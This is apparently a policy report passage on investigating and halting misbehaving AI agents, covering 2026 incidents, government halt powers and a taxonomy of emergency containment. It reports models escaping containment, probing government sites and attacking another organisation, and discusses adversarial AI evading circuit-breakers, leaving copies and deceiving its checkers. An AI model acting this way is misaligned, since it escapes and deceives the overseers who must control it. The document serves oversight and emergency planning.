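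Staffing may be the tightest limit on investigations. If a thorough investigation takes three people three months, twenty a year would need 15 full-time investigators, and many people with the right skills work for the companies they would be investigating. The US database of software vulnerabilities shows how quickly a backlog can form. Chocron and colleagues report that NIST processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind until it began to prioritise by risk.

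An AI regulator would also have to choose which incidents to investigate. Forwarding a victim's report and ordering a company to keep its logs take very little staff time, so the regulator could do both for almost every incident. It could save full investigations for the most serious incidents and a few minor ones picked at random. A company would then have to keep good records even of events it didn't expect anyone to ask about.

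## Stopping a system and responding to an emergency

An investigation may take months, but someone has to stop a misbehaving agent immediately, usually before anyone knows why it misbehaved. On 20 September 2026, an internal OpenAI research model got out of its restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Nearly all of the delay came after detection, whereas OpenAI had taken 11 days to notice the Hugging Face attack two months earlier.

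### From the decision to the restart

The first seven of the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October cover preparation, detection, response and recovery. gHale (2026) says in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that they are meant especially for models not yet on the market or running with reduced safeguards.

The agencies want companies to decide largely in advance when to stop an agent. They recommend a written policy that sets a response for each of several defined scenarios, and software that enforces it automatically. For example, if an agent contacts an address outside its approved list, the software might pause the run and call an engineer. The agencies also recommend drills. A drill that stops a real run would be more useful than a discussion, because it would test whether the off switch works. It is unclear why nobody stopped the September run as soon as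 the alert was acknowledged, but staff may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had already stopped it.

The guidance calls for ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly. An operator might block a single payment, keep the agent running without a network connection, or end the run. Ending the run is the surest option, but it can destroy evidence such as temporary files and the contents of the computer's memory.

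The agencies list collecting evidence before shutting down, which makes sense if the agent can do no further harm while staff copy its records. If it is still attacking another organisation, staff should stop it first and accept that they may lose some evidence. The agencies also advise companies to run agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning computers set up for one task and then discarded. This gives an agent fewer places to leave something behind, but any evidence on the computer is lost when the company discards it, so the logs need to go to separate storage while the agent is still running.

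After the halt, staff have to look for anything that could restart the activity, such as scheduled jobs, extra accounts or other copies of the agent. Mapping the possible hiding places beforehand makes this search much faster. The agencies recommend doing so, with particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. After the search, staff can cancel the agent's credentials and restore damaged systems from clean backups.

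The seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. After the September escape, OpenAI said it would restart work only once it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing. It also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) went further and said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run continues that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI would like these documents eventually to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but it acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI will be difficult. An outside reviewer would make such a document more convincing, because the company that writes it loses money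 each day training is paused.

### What a 35-second halt leaves out

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all the work models do on the company's research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing. The system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other parts of the company's infrastructure fail, and if Control Room itself breaks, the models stop producing output.

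That would have made a large difference on 20 September. The manual stop came up to about 168 minutes after the escape began, enough time for an agent that acts every five seconds to take about 2,000 actions. If staff had ordered a halt when they acknowledged the alert and it had taken effect 35 seconds later, the escape would have lasted less than 19 minutes. The same agent would have taken about 220 actions in that time, only seven of them during the 35 seconds.

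The figure leaves out the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. In the Hugging Face attack, a 35-second halt would have made almost no difference unless detection had also been faster. The figure also applies only to model output, not to programs that an agent has already started on someone else's computer or messages it has already sent. If 1,200 agents each acted every five seconds, they would take 8,400 actions in the 35 seconds before the halt took effect.

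Control Room covers research, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI could stop an agent in a customer's business. A regulator could ask for the equivalent time for products, the slowest result in recent drills, and how often the halt failed. It could also ask who may order a halt at night, because a fast switch is of limited use if the engineer on duty must first get a senior executive's approval.

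### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI also paused development twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety framework.

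OpenAI announced this pause 29 days after it found out, on 20 July, that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The agents had stopped long before the pause, so it was not an emergency stop. It was still worthwhile because it gave OpenAI time to tighten security.

OpenAI's pause after the September escape was its second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It covered training, evaluation and the use of tools by the most capable models. It lasted from 20 September to 1 October, but the company did not announce it until 25 September. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment.

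Other developers have made smaller changes. After its own incidents, Anthropic froze the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

These pauses were expensive for the companies, which is some evidence that they took the problem seriously. But each company chose what to pause and when to resume. An outside body could check a future pause fairly easily by reading the records of a system like Control Room, which should list every job that was running.

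The same Chinese report says that ChatGPT and OpenAI's public developer interface ran normally during the September pause. That was reasonable, since the escape involved an internal model, but it means that neither pause tested what would happen if OpenAI had to stop a product that other people depend on.

### Why a product is harder to stop than a test

When a developer tests an agent, it usually owns the computers, employs the people monitoring it and can end the test without harming anyone. Once the model is on the market, thousands of organisations may run it for different purposes. Microsoft warns that a gap in one safety filter can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees any of them.

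Several parties can stop part of the activity, but most of their options leave something running:

| Action | Who can take it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| End one session | The deployer or the developer | Other sessions, and jobs that the agent scheduled elsewhere |
| Cancel the agent's credentials | The deployer, or whoever issued them | Anything that needs no login, and access through other accounts |
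| Suspend one customer | The developer or hosting company | The same fault at other customers |
| Move every customer to an older model | The developer or hosting company | Any fault that the older model shares |
| Withdraw the model | The developer, or a government that can compel it | Copies on computers that the developer doesn't control |

Suppose 5,000 companies use a model, and 20 of them report that their agents have been sending payments nobody approved. If the fault is in the model, suspending those 20 leaves the other 4,980 exposed. Withdrawing the model protects them all but interrupts services that seem to be working. The developer could instead switch off payments for everyone and leave other functions running while it investigates. This would probably be the best first response, but it's possible only if the developer controls the payment tool, and deployers often build that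 tool themselves.

Deployers may be unwilling or unable to stop using an AI system. A hospital that uses an agent to assign beds could switch it off in a minute but might need a day to bring in enough staff to do the work by hand. Moving to an older model may not work either, because the hospital's software may no longer work properly with it. Each deployer that provides an essential service therefore needs a fallback it has tested, for example by running without the agent for a few hours every quarter.

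Evidence is also harder to collect from products. Microsoft observes that standard security monitoring doesn't capture signals such as unusual patterns in a model's output, and that privacy settings further reduce the records available to investigators. The cause may also be a combination of the model, the deployer's changes to it and the information a user supplied. A deployer might therefore restart an agent without finding a single defect that explains what happened.

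Official guidance for deployers is less developed. In November, NIST listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as something to clarify in future work. Japan AISI's document addresses organisations that deploy and operate AI, including their senior managers and security teams, but it sets out perspectives on incident response rather than a list of best practices. In the payments example, the 20 companies and the developer could each reasonably wait for the other to act. Contracts could prevent this by specifying who must stop the agent and how quickly.

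### Who may order a halt

A company can stop its own AI system at any time, but a government needs a legal power to make it do so. The clearest US example in 2026 came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the case and concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice, even though a 2026 executive order called for voluntary government access to leading models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

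The case shows that a government can take a widely used model off the market without a new law. Any customer that had built a service on one of the two models would have had to switch to a different model or wait 19 days. However, export controls mainly restrict who may receive a technology. They are an awkward way to deal with an agent misbehaving inside the company that made it, and they don't specify what evidence of misbehaviour should trigger an order or what the developer must fix before the order ends.

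The EU's power is more explicit. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. But these measures apply to models on the market, so they may not cover a research prototype like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation giving the US government broader powers, including the power to block risky training, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

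Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. The charge is plausible, because a large developer can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and Anthropic knows better than most legislators which requirements it could already meet. Yet some of the plan would work against Anthropic's interests. The waiting period would probably hurt the leading developers most, because they are the ones with a much stronger model to use.

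Amodei's motives matter less than the details of the rules, which legislators could still settle. The charge of self-interest would be weaker if the rules exempted small developers, the government chose the evaluators, and a company could quickly appeal an order in court. It would be more plausible if existing developers helped decide who else may train a large model.

A government power to order a halt could also let companies slow down without having to agree among themselves, which may break competition law. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's support for Amodei's earlier call to slow development had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. An order from a regulator would apply to every company at once and wouldn't require any agreement between them.

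These powers mostly concern models and training. None clearly lets an official tell a hospital or a power company to disconnect an agent within the hour. A sector's own regulator might already have such a power, but it would need to know which companies use the faulty model. A register of the models that essential services use would help.

### When stopping one system isn't enough

Gruetzemacher's taxonomy, published in May 2026, covers much larger emergencies than any of that year's incidents. It first sorts them by how hard it would be to regain control. If regaining control would be impossible, no response plan can help, and only prevention is useful. If it would be extremely costly, governments need a plan, and the right plan depends on whether the cause is accidental or adversarial.

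For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which automatically slow or disconnect systems when something passes a set limit. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have a similar rapid shutdown. People can reset circuit-breakers soon after they trip. An adversarial system would try to get around them, so for that case Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe steps. Each step needs approval from a higher authority and stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

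The measures fall into three classes according to how much they disrupt critical infrastructure:

| Class | Circuit-breakers for an accident | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant restrictions on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against it |
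| 1: significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency control of computing | Shutting or dividing networks, denying computing power, an international response |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage |

Class 0 measures can include closing a whole data centre. Every incident described earlier would have needed Class 0 measures at most, and few would have been "extremely costly" to bring under control. Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could cut off medicine, food and water for billions of people.

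After containing a system, responders still need to remove the cause of the emergency before anyone lifts the restrictions, or the emergency may begin again. Gruetzemacher calls this threat neutralization. After an accident, it might be as easy as switching off the mechanism through which several agents were influencing each other. It would be harder with an adversarial system, which might have left copies elsewhere or might deceive the people checking it. The surest remedy would be to replace the affected networks and computers, but Gruetzemacher thinks this is unlikely to happen unless the damage is close to existential.

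### A run on medicines

Suppose hospitals, pharmacies and wholesalers across a country all use AI agents to order medicines. A rumour of a shortage leads some agents to order early. Others see stocks falling and order more. Within an hour, without any agent breaking its instructions, they have ordered two months' supply of several drugs, and the agents that run delivery firms have sent their lorries to the wrong places.

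Officials would first ask how hard it is to regain control. If hospitals can easily go back to ordering by telephone, Gruetzemacher wouldn't count this as a loss of control. But if few hospitals have staff who know how to do that, and patients would die during the weeks it took to restore normal supply, then regaining control would be extremely costly but not impossible.

The cause looks accidental, so a circuit-breaker is the right measure. The wholesalers' software might automatically hold any order more than 50% above the previous week's. Gruetzemacher says that if a circuit-breaker fails, the default should be disconnection. But hospitals should still receive last week's quantities of medicine, because patients could die if all deliveries stopped.

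Engineers then find that the agents were all reacting to the same live figures for national stocks. They delay the figures by a day and restart a few hospitals' agents in a "safe mode", in which a person approves each order. If orders stay normal for several days, the engineers can restart the agents at more hospitals. Staff also need to cancel the excess orders and move drugs to the places that ran short.

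Now suppose that, while the orders are on hold, new ones arrive from accounts that no hospital recognises, and several agents' logs stop. Officials may be dealing with an adversary, so the circuit-breaker should not reset automatically. They might isolate the data centre that runs the agents, which is still a Class 0 measure. If the orders continued, officials might shut down parts of a cloud provider's network, a Class 1 measure that could also cut off access to patients' records and disrupt card payments.

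The strange accounts could also belong to criminals taking advantage of the confusion. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling accidental cases from adversarial ones is very important, but leaves detection and verification to future work. Officials would do best to start with measures that help in either case, such as limiting orders and preserving logs, and to keep them in place until somebody has explained the accounts.

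The medicines case involves only one country. Gruetzemacher admits that the framework does not cover international coordination in enough depth, although no single country could manage a widely distributed system alone. Even shutting down the internet might fail. Vermeer, a RAND researcher whom Gruetzemacher cites, found that a complete global shutdown would be particularly difficult.

### China's four phases

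China has added AI to the emergency system it already uses for natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues explain that the country's Emergency Response Law sets out four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding and rescuing people, and repairing the damage and rebuilding. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

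Under the guidelines, providers should invest in preparation, automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly, and assess their own response afterwards. The guidelines are written for public services, so they address stopping a product more directly than the US guidance does. Unlike the US guidance and Gruetzemacher's taxonomy, the larger system already assigns responsibilities and has ways to mobilise resources quickly, so officials would not have to create a chain of command during a crisis.

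But an emergency response system built for floods won't necessarily work for an AI agent that can act thousands of times an hour. Zhang and colleagues find that much technical work remains, and that Chinese AI rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. They suggest requiring developers to adopt frontier safety policies, in which a company commits in advance to particular safeguards if its model reaches a dangerous level of capability. A voluntary Chinese framework from 2025 already works this way. If a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds protections, and crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

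These policies fit the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare them to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and say they are more interested in the building codes. Prevention is probably the better investment for most AI risks, but in the medicines case officials would already need a way to respond to the emergency.

RAND's work concentrates on that later stage. Gruetzemacher describes the framework by Somani and colleagues as emphasising organisational readiness and coordination among many parties. These are hard to judge on paper, so governments need to test them with exercises. In an exercise based on the medicines case, organisers could give health officials, wholesalers and an AI developer only the facts they would have in the first hour, then ask who can hold the orders. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises two more questions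 that organisers could include: who speaks to the public when false messages are spreading, and who keeps governments in contact if normal communications fail. The exercise could reveal, before a real emergency, that two participants each thought the other was responsible.

### False alarms and resilience

Stopping a system costs something even when the alarm is real, and when it's false there is no benefit to set against the cost. A simple rule is to halt if the expected harm that a halt would prevent is greater than its cost. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, L the harm a halt would then prevent, and C the cost of halting, the rule is:

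halt if p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

With some invented figures, it gives very different answers for different measures:

| Measure | Cost of halting | Harm prevented if the alarm is real | Halt if the alarm is at least this likely to be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one session | $5 | $10,000 | 0.05% |
| Stop one bank's agents for an hour | $50,000 | $5 million | 1% |
| Withdraw a model everywhere for a day | $200 million | $2 billion | 10% |

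In the earlier monitoring example, about 0.8% of flags were correct after a second reviewer checked them. That would be enough to justify pausing the session, but not to justify either of the larger measures. Companies should therefore start with small, easily reversible halts and use the pause to find out whether they need a larger one. The rule is less helpful for an unprecedented catastrophe, where nobody can estimate p or L with any confidence.

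Gruetzemacher makes a similar argument about infrastructure. A class of containment is justified when the damage from the AI system is roughly as large as the damage the containment would do. This rightly sets a very high bar for shutting down power or networks. But an adversarial system could be much easier to contain before the damage reaches that level, so officials have to consider the harm they expect as well as the harm they can already see.

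Automatic circuit-breakers need an especially low rate of false alarms because they act without asking anyone. Suppose a national one checks conditions every hour and wrongly trips once in 10,000 checks. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the chance of at least one false shutdown each year is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁸⁷⁶⁰ ≈ 58%

A circuit-breaker that often trips for no reason may lose support, and operators may raise its threshold or disconnect it. Requiring two independent signals before it trips would make false shutdowns extremely rare, but two sensors that read the same faulty data aren't independent.

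Investment in resilience reduces the harm caused by a halt. If the hospitals in the medicines case kept two weeks of essential drugs and enough staff to order by hand, officials could stop the agents on much weaker evidence. Halving the harm (C in the formula) halves the probability needed to justify a halt. Gruetzemacher expects leaders to be more willing to authorise severe measures if they know that people will still have food, medicine and power.

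Gruetzemacher recommends a second kind of resilience, meant to keep an extremely damaging emergency from becoming impossible to resolve. For example, large power plants could keep a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass through a computer network, and hardware in autonomous robots could require regular authorisation from people. These measures would rely on physical and mathematical limits, so that engineers don't have to outsmart a highly capable system.

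Much of this spending would be useful even if no AI system ever escaped control, so a government that doubts the more extreme AI scenarios could still find it worthwhile. Reserve medicines also help in an epidemic, and manual power controls help after an ordinary cyberattack. Gruetzemacher adds that resilience might deter an AI system from trying to seize control by making success look less certain. That is much more speculative, because it assumes the system would weigh its chances.

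Resilience may be less politically tractable than Gruetzemacher claims, because reserves and spare staff cost money every year and their benefits are invisible until something goes wrong. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher finds that no state has acted on their work. Governments could start smaller by requiring hospitals, banks and power companies to show once a year that they can run their most important services for three days without AI agents. Those that failed would learn which staff or supplies they lacked, and officials would learn where halting the agents would do the most damage.
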